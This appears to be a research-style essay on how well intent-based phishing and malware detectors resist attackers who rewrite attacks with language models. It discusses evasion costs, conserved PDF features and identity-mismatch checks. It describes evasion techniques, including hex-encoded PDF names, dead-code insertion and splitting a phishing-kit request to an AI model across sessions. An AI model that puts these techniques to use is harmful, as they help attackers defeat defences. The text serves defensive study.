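# Do intent-level features stay invariant when attackers adapt with generative AI?

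## What pattern detectors and intent detectors look at

An attack detector is a program that estimates whether an incoming item, such as an email, a file or a request to a language model, is part of an attack. Spam filters and antivirus scanners are familiar examples, and AI companies now run similar programs on the requests people send to their models. Most detectors learn from past attacks, which tended to have recognisable surface features, such as stock phrases, reused code or the same clumsy greeting. Language models let attackers change these features with little effort. Many defenders have therefore turned to detectors that look for an attack's goal, because they expect goals to change more slowly than these features.

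### One message in three wordings

Phishing is posing as a trusted sender to get a password, money or access out of the recipient. One phishing email in the Nazario collection, a public archive, has the subject line "Urgent". The sender warns that the recipient's account will stop sending mail unless they complete an upgrade within 24 hours, supplies a link, and threatens suspension. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) print this email beside a rewrite they prepared as an example for GPT-4o to imitate. In the rewrite, the sender greets Kevin by name, mentions that an upgrade is available and offers the link. The rewrite drops the deadline and the threat but keeps the words "account" and "upgrade", which also appear in plenty of honest email.

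The attacker might then ask for another version and get a help-desk note that thanks staff for their patience during a mailbox move and invites them to sign in on a new page to check their folders. The three messages no longer share any distinctive wording, but all three senders still want the reader to follow a link and, most likely, type a password into a page the sender controls.

A detector first turns a message into features, meaning measurable properties such as whether the word "urgent" occurs or how many links there are. It then combines the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simpler models that Afane and colleagues tested, each feature x has a weight w learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and

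score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 2 for "urgent", 1.5 each for "24 hours" and "suspension", and 0.5 for "click", and that b is −3. The original email contains all four terms, so the sum is 2.5 and the score is 0.92. The first rewrite keeps only "click" and scores 0.08. The help-desk note has none of them and scores 0.05. If the detector flags messages that score above a threshold of 0.5, it catches the original and lets both rewrites reach the inbox. Real detectors use many more features, but they can share this weakness. In a sample of 200 emails, Afane and colleagues found that keywords such as "urgent", "royal family" and "large payment" contributed heavily to separating traditional phishing from legitimate mail.

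Lowering the threshold to 0.06 would catch the first rewrite, but it would also flag every harmless email that contains "click". A detector that flags everything catches every attack but is useless, so any test of a detector has to report two numbers together. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

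How many false positives are tolerable depends on the user, but for email the answer is usually very few. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on filters in live use, pointed out that a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while deleting a legitimate message unseen can have serious consequences. One early filter he describes flagged a message only when its estimated probability of being spam reached 0.999. At a false positive rate of 1%, a filter loses a hundred of every ten thousand legitimate messages. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for the two rates because it changes with the proportion of spam, which is unstable. In one month of email that Fawcett examined, spam made up between 32% and 90% of a day's messages.

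### Patterns, intent and plausibility

The worked example used only pattern-level features, which are properties of the attack's surface. An intent-level feature is tied to what the attack must achieve. A plausibility feature measures whether the story in an input fits known facts. All three types occur wherever people build detectors.

| Feature type | Email | Malware | Request to a language model |
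|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-level | The word "urgent" | The file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its bytes | The words "phishing page" |
| Intent-level | A request to enter a password | Encryption of the victim's files | A request for a web page that collects passwords |
| Plausibility | The claimed sender does not own the sending domain | A scriptable image file has a name that makes it look like a PDF | The user claims to be testing their own employer's staff, but the page imitates an unrelated bank |

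Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) defines it as the main action that an email explicitly asks of the reader, and sorts emails into following a link, opening an attachment, replying, or unknown. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) uses a similar list, with a category for emails that steer the victim to a phone call or another channel outside email. Such labels are useful because a rewrite that changes the label has also changed the attack.

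Intent labels also have two drawbacks. The tool that extracts them from the text, usually a language model, makes mistakes. Toth and colleagues ran five models on 99 hand-labelled emails, five times each. The best model matched the experts in all five runs on 98% of the emails, and the worst did so on 62%. The more basic drawback is that a bank's genuine notice also asks the customer to follow a link and sign in, so the requested action may stay the same in every rewrite of an attack and still fail to distinguish it from legitimate email.

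A plausibility feature can supply the missing distinction. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that relies little on how phishing usually sounds. It extracts the identity that the sender claims and looks up the email domains that belong to that identity. It raises an alarm if the sender's actual domain is not among them and the email calls for some action. In the paper's example, someone claims to write for a computer security conference from an address that the conference does not own. The same check applies to all three wordings of the upgrade message. Each sender poses as the recipient's own mail administrators, so the detector can check whether the address belongs to the organisation.

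This goes further than the authentication that mail servers already perform, which confirms that a message came from the domain it names. An attacker who registers a domain and sends from it passes that check. Liu and colleagues found that 90% of the phishing emails in one open repository were sent this way, and only 10% forged the sender's address.

Some detectors described as intent-based are harder to classify. *Prompted Contextual Vectors for Spear-Phishing Detection* (Nahmias, Engelberg and colleagues, 2024) uses several language models, prompted with questions about each email, such as whether it conveys urgency or contains a suspicious link. The answers, expressed as probabilities, become the detector's features, which the paper describes as capturing malicious intent. But urgency is a persuasion technique, and the first rewrite of the upgrade message left it out. A question about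 urgency is more robust than a search for the word "urgent" because it covers every way of hurrying the reader, but it still tracks something the attack doesn't need.

The word "intent" is also ambiguous for requests to a language model, because a user can state any purpose. *Magnet* (2026), a proposal for detecting misuse spread over several sessions, gives the example of a user who prefaces a worrying question by claiming to be a student researching the topic for a class. That claim is intent in the everyday sense, but it is easy to invent, so for detection it belongs with the wording. The intent-level feature here is what the outputs would let someone do, which a false claim doesn't change. In the case study in *Magnet*, the user asks separately for a site migration, a password-reset email and a clean-up of demo content. Each request looks innocent, but together the outputs make a working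 phishing kit.

### Why defenders expect goals to outlast wording

The argument is that an attacker can drop a phrase and lose nothing, but the attack is pointless unless it obtains the password or the money. Security practitioners made this argument well before language models. David Bianco drew up the "Pyramid of Pain" in 2013 and developed it further in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). It ranks the traces an attacker leaves by how hard they are for the attacker to change. Hashes are at the bottom, since flipping a single unused bit in a file produces an unrelated hash. Network addresses and domain names are a little higher, followed by the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's methods. A defender who can detect the methods forces the attacker to learn new ones or give up. The MITRE analysts Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) build on this idea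 in *Summiting the Pyramid*, where they call a detection robust if it stays accurate as attackers find new ways to carry out a technique.

Language models have made the features at the bottom of the pyramid easier for attackers to change, while defenders hope those at the top remain about as hard to change as before. In an experiment cited by Afane and colleagues, Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised phishing emails to more than 600 British members of parliament for a fraction of a cent each. At that price, attackers can word the email differently for every victim.

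Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) supports the defenders' case with the concrete example of a phishing campaign that the company blocked in August 2025. The emails carried an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts, named to look like a six-page PDF. The attackers, probably with a language model's help, had disguised the malicious code as a long string of business words such as "revenue" and "shares". The disguise was new, but the campaign was still detectable because the emails were addressed to their own sender, with the real targets in blind copy, and the file sent victims to a domain already linked to phishing. Microsoft concludes that such signals stay largely the same whether a human or a model wrote the code.

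That is probably right, but a feature can be unaffected by AI authorship without being necessary to the attack. These attackers could have addressed their emails normally, renamed the file and bought a new domain, which Bianco ranks among the easier things to replace. The case shows only that one group of attackers changed their code but not these other features.

The research evidence for the expectation is encouraging but far from general. Nahmias and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ordinary phishing and harmless mail, then tested it on 333 targeted phishing emails written by a language-model system. With their question-based features, it caught 96% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. With the best general-purpose text representation they compared, it caught 63% at a false positive rate of 9%. A survey, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), describes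 the result as robustness to concept drift, on the grounds that the features reflect malicious intent and not style. However, the experiment covered only one change, from older phishing to the output of one system, and nobody was trying to evade the features.

### Three grades of opponent

How severe a test is depends on who changes the attack and what they know. The mildest opponent ignores the detector. Fraud tactics change and software gets updated, so a detector trained on last year's data gradually becomes less accurate. This kind of change in the data is called concept drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it as a change over time in P(X, y), the joint distribution of the features X and the label y, which here is "attack" or "harmless". Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y|X), drift can change how common the features are, how likely each label is given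 those features, or both. If parcel notices double in December while the same share of them is fraudulent, only P(X) changes. Fawcett recounts that when the "Nigerian money" scam spread, the word "nigeria" went from being a weak sign of spam to a strong one, which is a change in P(y|X).

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) explains that security researchers commonly call all the different shifts concept drift because they are hard to disentangle in a finite sample. It also notes that malware drifts more than harmless software. Drift in one kind of attack can spread to another. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) points out that phishing is often the first step in a malware attack, and links the growing sophistication of phishing to the rapid evolution of malware.

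However, the attacks in a dated archive never come only from attackers who ignore the detector. Fawcett distinguished spam that changed because a new scam was popular from spam that changed because senders were dodging filters, for instance by writing "v.ia.g.ra", and both kinds arrived in the same inboxes.

Fixed rewriting is a harder test. Someone rewrites known attacks, nowadays with a language model, but gets no feedback from the detector under test. The person may well be trying to evade detectors in general, as Afane and colleagues were. Toth and colleagues produced six variants of each of 3,300 emails, changing the length and the organisations named but keeping the requested action the same. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) applies the method to requests for phishing emails, using 50 variants of each of 35 malicious prompts. The variants differ in word choice, tone and structure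 but keep the malicious purpose. Experiments like these are popular partly because they are repeatable and inexpensive.

The adaptive attacker knows the detector or can probe it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes the resulting drift, which differs from ordinary drift because only the malicious items change, and they change to defeat the particular detector in use. The attacker can do this without seeing the detector's internals. In the paper's simulated attacks, the attacker submits trial items, notes which ones the detector accepts, and generates many more similar to those. An intent-level feature that has survived years of ordinary drift and thousands of rewrites made without knowledge of the detector may never have been tested against an attacker looking for its weak point.

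### A relative question and an absolute one

The expectation about intent-level features combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The relative claim is that intent-level detectors lose less performance than pattern detectors when attacks change. The absolute claim is that they lose so little that a defender can rely on them. Both concern invariance, which is roughly a feature's tendency to keep the same relation to the label under a stated set of changes.

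Suppose a pattern detector and an intent-level detector each catch 95 of 100 phishing emails at a false positive rate of 1%. After attackers rewrite the emails with generative AI, the pattern detector catches 40 and the intent-level detector catches 70 at the same false positive rate. The intent-level detector's catch rate falls much less, but it still lets 30 of 100 emails reach an inbox instead of 5, and a phisher who writes to a whole company may need only one employee to answer.

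## Stating the invariance claim so that it can fail

Neither the relative nor the absolute claim can fail until someone specifies which changes to an attack the claim covers and what has to stay the same. Otherwise, a supporter can explain away any missed attack by saying that it was no longer the same attack or that a better detector would have caught it.

### Three claims inside one

The argument that an attacker's goal persists when the wording changes conflates three claims. The goal claim is that the attacker still wants the same thing, such as the victim's password. The trace claim is that this goal leaves an observable trace in the detector's input for every version of the attack. The reading claim is that the detector recognises that trace in every version. The goal claim is easy to believe, but it doesn't imply either of the others.

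An attacker's goal can persist without leaving a trace in the email, as in callback phishing. Wyoming Enterprise Technology Services' *Callback phishing* explains that the victim gets a message that seems to come from a real company and urges them to phone a number. The scammer then asks for the login details during the call, so a detector that searches emails for password requests will find nothing.

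The email does contain other traces, such as the phone number. *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, describes scammers who reuse one number across emails with different subject lines and attachment formats, which lets researchers link the campaigns. But a number lasts a median of only 14 days, because the scammers rotate through blocks of numbers to avoid filters. So a defender who claims that some trace always remains has to name that trace in advance.

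The reading claim can fail even when the trace remains. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written by language models, compared three ways of rewriting 1,600 phishing messages. One mostly swapped in synonyms, one followed fixed rules, and one let a language model rewrite fairly freely. The choice of method significantly changed which messages the detectors caught. After free rewriting, phrases about logins and accounts were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the messages the two best detectors missed than in those they caught.

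Chen and colleagues argue that the rewrites kept the original purpose and requested action. If so, the failure was in reading the rewrites. However, they measured the cues by looking for typical words and phrases, so a missing cue could mean that the request became politer or that it became too vague to count as a request. A better reader would fix the problem only if the request had become politer.

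Readings also vary with the model, as Toth and colleagues found, and with the prompt, even when the attacker does nothing. Eilertsen and colleagues asked language models to name the type of phishing in a set of 100 emails. Adding two example emails per type to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 86% to 95% and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 88% to 79%. These shifts amount to only a handful of emails, but they came entirely from the prompt.

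### Which rewrites count

Some limit on the rewrites is necessary, since an attacker can remove any feature by sending a blank email. The natural limit is that the attack must still be worth making. Let z be an attack, such as one phishing email, and let V(z) be its payoff, meaning what the attacker can expect to earn if it reaches the victim. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the rewrites that count are

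R_ρ(z) = { z′ : V(z′) ≥ ρ × V(z) }.

With ρ = 0.8, the set contains every version that keeps at least 80% of the payoff. A feature φ is invariant for this attack at level ρ if

φ(z′) = φ(z) for every z′ in R_ρ(z).

The definition fits both the trace claim and the reading claim. For the trace claim, φ is the property itself, as a careful human judge would record it. For the reading claim, φ is the detector's output. (Invariant learning, a branch of machine learning, uses the word for relations that hold across different subsets of the training data, which is a separate requirement.)

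Even a thousand rewrites that leave the feature unchanged do not prove invariance, because a single rewrite that changes it would refute the claim. An average over many rewrites can therefore mislead, since an attacker needs only one version that works and can then send it to everyone.

The definition also shows that one kind of test is circular. Toth and colleagues deliberately kept the requested action the same across their variants, so their experiment can show whether a model still identifies the action correctly. It can't show that attackers have to make that request, because it excluded every version without it. A test of the trace claim has to hold the payoff fixed and let the request vary.

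### What an attacker can actually build

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, where an attack is a list of numbers, from the problem space, where it is a real program or message. An attacker may know exactly which numbers would fool the detector and still be unable to build a program or message that produces them. They list four constraints on the objects an attacker can use. The table compares their attack on Android malware detectors with an illustrative phishing email.

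| Constraint | Android malware | Phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add code from harmless apps, remove nothing | Reword, add or delete text, but not edit the recipient's own records |
| Preserved semantics | The app still does its damage | The victim still hands over the password |
| Plausibility | The app looks and runs like a normal app | The recipient believes the message |
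| Robustness to preprocessing | The added code survives tools that strip unused code | The changes survive a mail server that strips hidden text |

An object is plausible here if a person inspecting it would take it for a normal one. This is different from a plausibility feature that checks a story against known facts.

The constraints can help the defender. When Pierazzi and colleagues transplant code into an app, they must also include the other code it needs to work. This changes further features, which they call side-effect features, and may push the detector's score in either direction. Likewise, a scammer who replaces a direct request with a conversation creates a thread of several messages, which a detector might notice. Evasion in feature space is therefore necessary for a real evasion but does not guarantee one, so tests that only edit feature values can overstate the danger.

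They can also understate it. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector that checks an Android app for components such as permissions and web addresses, and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. They took code from harmless apps and inserted it into malware behind conditions that are always false, so the code never runs but DREBIN still counts it. Against both versions, every modified app that their tools could produce without errors evaded detection. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. The hardened version forced the attacker to add more features, but adding them was so easy that it made no practical difference.

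Researchers can check the preserved-semantics constraint for malware by running the program, but no such check exists for a scam, because its payoff depends on how people respond. Any estimate of V for phishing therefore relies on a substitute, such as a trial with volunteers or a judge's opinion that the message would still work.

### From "cannot change" to "costly to change"

Few features are likely to stay constant over every rewrite that preserves the payoff, and defenders don't need them to. It is enough that changing the feature costs the attacker more than it brings in. If p(z′) is the chance that version z′ gets past the detector and c(z′) is the cost of producing it, the attacker's best reply is the version that maximises

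p(z′) × V(z′) − c(z′).

If even the best version has a negative value, a rational attacker gives up or looks for another target.

This approach goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. The spammer knows the filter exactly, so p is either 0 or 1. The rule then simplifies to finding the lowest-cost change that gets through and making it if the cost is less than the value of getting through. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the same rule. It scores acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so the gain from evasion is 2 and the attacker changes the input only if the cost is below 2.

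Hardt and colleagues also point out that most features of a spam message are technically easy to change, and that the real cost is lost revenue. A spammer can change the number of words without losing revenue, but deleting the link to the malware defeats the message's purpose. In the formula above, lost revenue lowers V(z′), while c(z′) covers the effort.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the rule on a collection with 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost 1 unit for each word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. A standard filter missed 94 of the original spam messages, all 481 after the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A filter designed to anticipate these changes did much better, missing 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. But its designers knew the spammer's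 gains and losses, and the spammer knew the standard filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. A real attacker has to estimate p, and *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that finding the best response to an uncertain classifier can be computationally hard.

### How a cheaper conversation changes the best reply

The following numbers are invented. A scam is worth 10 units to the attacker if it gets past the defender's detector. Rewording it costs 0.01 units. Replacing its direct request for a password with a long, friendly conversation that leads up to the request costs 3, because someone has to write the replies. The detector is intent-level and looks for direct requests. It catches 95% of the original messages, 70% of the reworded ones and 45% of the conversations.

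| Version | Chance of evasion | Net gain when a conversation costs 3 | Net gain when a conversation costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reworded | 0.30 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Conversation | 0.55 | 2.50 | 5.30 |

When the conversation costs 3 units, the attacker rewords the message and leaves the direct request in place, because the conversation's extra 0.25 chance of evasion is worth only 2.5 units. Once a language model writes the replies, the cost falls to 0.2 and the conversation becomes the better choice. The detector's catch rate then drops from 70% to 45%, although nobody has changed the detector and the attacker has learned nothing new about it.

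Suppose a pattern detector catches 40% of both the reworded messages and the conversations. Rewording earns 5.99 against that detector and remains the best reply at either price. The intent-level detector's lead thus shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5, so the relative claim is still true, but barely.

Whether the attacker switches depends on the scam's value as well as the cost. If the scam were worth 100 units, the attacker would earn 52 from the conversation even at the old cost, compared with 29.99 from rewording. So a feature can be costly enough to evade that it protects ordinary users, but still offer little protection to a company's finance director.

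The example also shows how to choose ρ. Suppose many victims lose patience, so a conversation that gets through earns only 6 units. At the new price, its net gain is 0.55 × 6 − 0.2 = 3.10, still slightly better than rewording. A test with ρ = 0.8 would exclude the conversation for losing too much of the payoff, making the direct request look more invariant than it is. The right ρ depends on how small a payoff attackers will accept, and cheap automation lowers that amount.

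Whether a detector is perfect can depend on the attacker's costs. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) constructs two cost functions, each of which has a classifier that makes no errors once people respond to it. But any classifier that is perfect under one cost function makes errors under the other.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) make the weaker claim measurable in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They define the minimal evasion cost of a detected attack as the lowest total cost of the changes needed to make the detector accept it. Their data cover 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features coded as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. A change that a phisher could make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes weeks costs four. Making a surface feature look fully legitimate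 costs 2 units, compared with 8 for the domain's age or the site's traffic.

Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of model, with accuracies from 93% to 97%, and searched for the lowest-cost way to evade each. The median minimal evasion cost was 2 for all four. For each model, three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. The explanation is what they call a cost floor. If half of the detected attacks can evade the model with a single change that costs 1 unit, the median can't exceed 1, however sophisticated the model is. Raising the median requires different features or changes that cost more.

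Adding hard-to-fake features doesn't help if an easy way around them remains. When the researchers kept only eight features, most of them hard to fake, the median was still 2, because the eight included the site's security certificate, which is easy to obtain. They then ruled out making the hard-to-fake features look fully legitimate. With that restriction, 17% to 19% of the phishing sites could not evade the three tree-based models within the budget, though every site could still evade the logistic regression model.

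Allagan and colleagues assigned these costs themselves. They also changed feature values without building the corresponding websites, so some of the evasions may be impossible in practice. The order of the costs is more credible than the amounts. Doubling the surface costs doubled the median for the model they tested, but the same three features stayed at the top.

### Features that never change and don't help

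A useful feature has to be hard for attackers to change and much more common in attacks than in harmless inputs. For example, no attacker can remove the recipient from an email, but having a recipient is useless for detection because every harmless email has one too.

The request to follow a link and sign in often fails this second condition, because banks make it too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every version of a scam contains this request and so do 8% of legitimate emails. A detector that flags the request catches every version of the scam, but also flags 800 of every 10,000 legitimate emails. How much overlap a defender can accept depends partly on how rare attacks are.

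Making a feature harder to evade can increase its overlap with legitimate email. Callback phishing evades a detector that looks for password requests. The defender could broaden the feature to "asks the reader to do something", which covers requests to share a password, open an attachment or make a phone call, but also most work emails.

Malware detection has a similar trade-off. In a monotonic classifier, adding features to a file can't lower its malware score, so an attacker can't hide malware by adding harmless code. Pierazzi and colleagues note that designers of such classifiers must select features that are hard to change, and that on Windows malware the approach produced many false positives and lowered the detection rate by an average of 13%. In the experiment by Allagan and colleagues, restricting the most accurate model to the eight mostly hard-to-fake features cut its accuracy from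 96.5% to 90.4%, before any attacker had responded.

A feature can stay constant in every attack and still become less useful for detecting attacks if honest senders start using the same tools. Chen and colleagues scored emails on 21 pairings of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority combined with scarcity. In text written by people, all the pairings they report scored higher in phishing than in harmless messages. In text written by language models, only two did, and by small margins, while twelve scored slightly higher in harmless messages. Both kinds of message were more persuasive when written by language models, and for most pairings the increase was larger in the harmless ones. The messages came from different collections, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

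A claim that can fail therefore has to specify the payoff, the attacker's budget and both error rates. For the invented scam, a defender might claim that the detector catches at least two thirds of every version that keeps half the payoff and costs no more than 1 unit to produce, while flagging at most one harmless email in a thousand. When a conversation cost 3 units, it was outside the budget, so its 45% catch rate did not count against the claim. At 0.2 units, the conversation is within the budget, and the same catch rate refutes the claim.

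## Choosing features the attack cannot do without

A defender who has fixed the payoff, the attacker's budget and the error rates still has to choose the detector's features. If the defender chooses them only because they separated past attacks from harmless inputs, attackers may be able to drop them without losing anything, so it is safer to start from what the attack has to do.

### Working backwards from the attack

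The defender first lists the tasks the attack must accomplish, then finds the trace each task leaves in data the defender can see. Next, the defender estimates how much effort the attacker would need to remove each trace and how many victims the attacker would lose by removing it. Finally, the defender checks how often harmless inputs leave the same trace. For the mailbox-upgrade email, the result might look like this.

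| What the attacker must do | Trace | Cost of removing it | Harmless inputs with the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose as the mail administrators | The sending domain does not belong to the claimed organisation | A hijacked account, or a vaguer claim that fewer readers trust | Newsletters sent through an outside mailing service |
| Get the reader to act | A request to follow a link | Low, since a phone number can replace the link | Most business email |
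| Collect the password | A login form on a page that the organisation does not own | Moderate, since someone has to collect it by phone or chat | Companies that use an outside login service |

The table leaves out the word "urgent" because no task requires it. None of the three traces is good enough alone. The mismatched domain is the hardest to remove, but it also occurs in honest newsletters, so a detector may need to combine it with another trace.

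Bianco's Pyramid of Pain helps estimate how hard a feature is for attackers to change, but not how often harmless inputs leave the same trace. MITRE's *Summiting the Pyramid* grades individual detection rules. Rules at the lowest level rely on values that change with every use, such as a file's hash, while rules at the highest level rely on behaviour common to every way of carrying out a technique. It also rates the source of the data, because an attacker who has broken into a computer can tamper with some logs more easily than others.

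The identity check in the table compares the sender's domain with the organisation that the sender claims to represent. Any new domain the attacker buys will fail the check too, as long as the claim stays the same. The pyramid places domain names near the bottom, but that ranking is about a particular domain on a blocklist, so it doesn't apply to this check.

### Conserved features in malicious PDFs

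Malicious PDFs suit this procedure because researchers can run a modified file and see whether the attack still works. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function. A PDF is a tree of objects, and SL2013, one of the detectors studied in the paper, records which paths through the tree a file contains. The path /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file, is likely to be conserved. /Names and /Pages, which can hold the script in place, are also likely to be conserved, although harmless files contain them too.

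One can test whether a feature meets the definition by altering one object in a working malicious file, opening the result in a sandbox (an isolated system that records what the file does) and checking whether the attack still runs. Tong and colleagues automated the search for features the attack needs and found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 among the 961 of its successor Hidost, and 4 among the 135 of PDFRate-B, which uses a file's content and metadata.

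Tong and colleagues could not have found the conserved features through ordinary statistics. When they forced a simple model to keep only the eight most useful features for SL2013, just three were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. Some of the strongest statistical signals come from what they call attacker "laziness", such as leaving the author field blank, which an attacker can fix in seconds.

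The robustness tests used EvadeML, an attack program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It receives the detector's score for each version, keeps the most promising ones and uses a sandbox to confirm that they still do damage. Robustness here is the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML fails to find a working version that evades the detector.

A classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features scored 100% but was still impractical. With the threshold set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of unmodified malicious files, because features such as /Pages are weak evidence of whether a file is harmful.

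Conserved features proved more useful as a constraint during training. In adversarial retraining, a simulated attacker alters known attacks until they evade the detector, the defender adds the altered versions to the training data, and the cycle repeats. Let x_M be the features of the original attack and x those of the altered version. The simulated attacker looks for the x that minimises

f(x) + λ × c(x_M, x), subject to x_i = x_M,i for every i in S.

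f is the detector's maliciousness score, c measures the size of the attacker's changes, λ sets the weight of those changes, and S is the set of conserved features. Without the condition on S, the simulated attacker may delete the script itself, and the detector then trains on attacks that couldn't harm anyone.

| Detector | Original robustness | Retrained with every feature changeable | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
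|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PDFRate-B was already as robust as it could be, but the constraint still improved its detection of unmodified malware. Ordinary retraining had weakened that detection at low false positive rates, and holding the conserved features fixed largely restored it.

The choice of features to fix matters. An expert might fix those that involve JavaScript, the scripting language most of these attacks use. Doing so raised SL2013 to 100%, which was better than the automatically chosen set did, but it raised Hidost to only 53%.

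Tong and colleagues also found attacks that evade detection by conserved features. The PDF format lets an attacker write a name such as /JavaScript in hexadecimal codes. PDF readers still decode the name, but the software that extracted PDFRate-B's features did not. The robustness of a classifier that used only the four conserved features fell to 0. In the previous section's terms, the trace was still in the file but the reading failed. The version retrained with conserved features held fixed kept a robustness of 98% because it also used the other 131 features.

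For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a web address or an attachment could be a conserved feature. Callback phishing is a counterexample because the scammer needs only a phone number.

### Checking a claimed identity

PiMRef relies on a different kind of trace. It uses four steps to compare a sender's claimed identity with the sending domain.

1. It renders the email as a page and reads the text off the image, which defeats the trick of hiding invisible characters between letters.
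2. A language model small enough to process an email in a few hundredths of a second marks the phrases that claim an identity and those that ask the reader to act. Liu and colleagues trained it on emails in which people had marked these phrases by hand.
3. A second model matches the claimed identity to a knowledge base of 3,650 organisations and their 4,536 email domains. It compares names by meaning and spelling, so that "payppall" should match PayPal and "payday" should not. If the sender claims to be a colleague, PiMRef checks whether the sender and recipient share a domain.
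4. It raises an alarm if the domains do not match and the email asks for some action.

When an organisation is missing from the knowledge base, a search program driven by a language model looks for its official website, collects the email addresses there and confirms that their domains can receive mail. The search runs in the background and takes about seven minutes. In a check of 100 organisations, 97% of the domains it found were correct, and it found 93% of the domains it should have found.

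PiMRef caught 91% of 2,053 phishing emails from the Nazario collection and 93% of 794 from a newer repository. It flagged 1.2% of one set of 2,103 harmless emails and 0.28% of another set of 90,155. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 14,672 invitations tailored to real researchers' public profiles. PiMRef caught 86% of these, while the widely used filter SpamAssassin caught 0.15%. One learned detector caught 96% but flagged nearly 15% of the harmless emails.

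The researchers then removed parts of PiMRef to see what each contributed. Without the requirement that the email ask for action, the false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 13.8%, while recall on the Nazario emails rose by only one percentage point. A request for action is a weak sign of phishing on its own, but requiring one removes most of the false alarms because legitimate emails that ask for action rarely contain an identity mismatch.

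Most of the remaining false alarms are genuine mismatches. For example, the US tax agency sent a newsletter through an outside service, and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote to subscribers from its parent company's domain. Exempting the ten most frequent senders, each only for the identity it legitimately uses, would remove 216 of the 250 false alarms in the larger collection.

An attacker can still evade PiMRef by claiming no clear identity, writing "KP" for the health company Kaiser Permanente, or using a hijacked account at the right organisation, because the detector then finds no contradiction. Forging the exact official address also evades PiMRef, which leaves that case to the mail server's authentication. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that a vague identity makes an email less believable, but they did not measure how many victims the attacker would lose. They also excluded messages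 such as "Hi, are you available?", which name no one and ask for nothing specific, although a scammer could use one to open a long conversation.

### A near-zero score and what may explain it

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which compares ten phishing detectors, seems to contradict these results. It reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between verdicts and true labels and is 1 for a perfect detector and around 0 for one that does no better than chance. PiMRef scored about 0.08 both on text written by people and on text written by language models. Its score stayed between −0.02 and 0.16 when the researchers varied only the language model that wrote the phishing.

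PiMRef scored almost the same on the two kinds of text, so generative rewriting probably did not cause the failure. It did badly even on human-written phishing, where Liu and colleagues had measured a recall above 90%. A more likely cause is the lack of a sender's address, which PiMRef needs to find a mismatch. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they supplied addresses, but they probably did not, because they limit their study to text, describe the detectors as "text-focused" and list unavailable production signals among the things that may have affected performance.

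Invented organisations may have contributed too. Liu and colleagues found that only 2,529 of the 8,308 emails in one public collection of machine-written phishing imitate a real organisation. PiMRef caught 84% of those. For the other 5,779, there is no official domain to compare with the sender's.

The benchmark's score for PiMRef is weak evidence against identity checking until someone repeats the benchmark with verified sender addresses. It does show that plausibility features fail when the outside data is missing. A detector of this type should report "unable to check" as a separate verdict, so that it doesn't treat a message as safe just because the address is missing.

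### Brand impersonation plus a request for credentials

PhishIntention applies a similar combination to websites. It takes a screenshot, finds the logo and compares it with a reference list of 277 brands. It raises an alarm if the logo matches a brand, the domain does not belong to that brand and the page asks for credentials, such as a password. The reasoning is that a phisher has to look like someone the victim trusts and collect the password somewhere.

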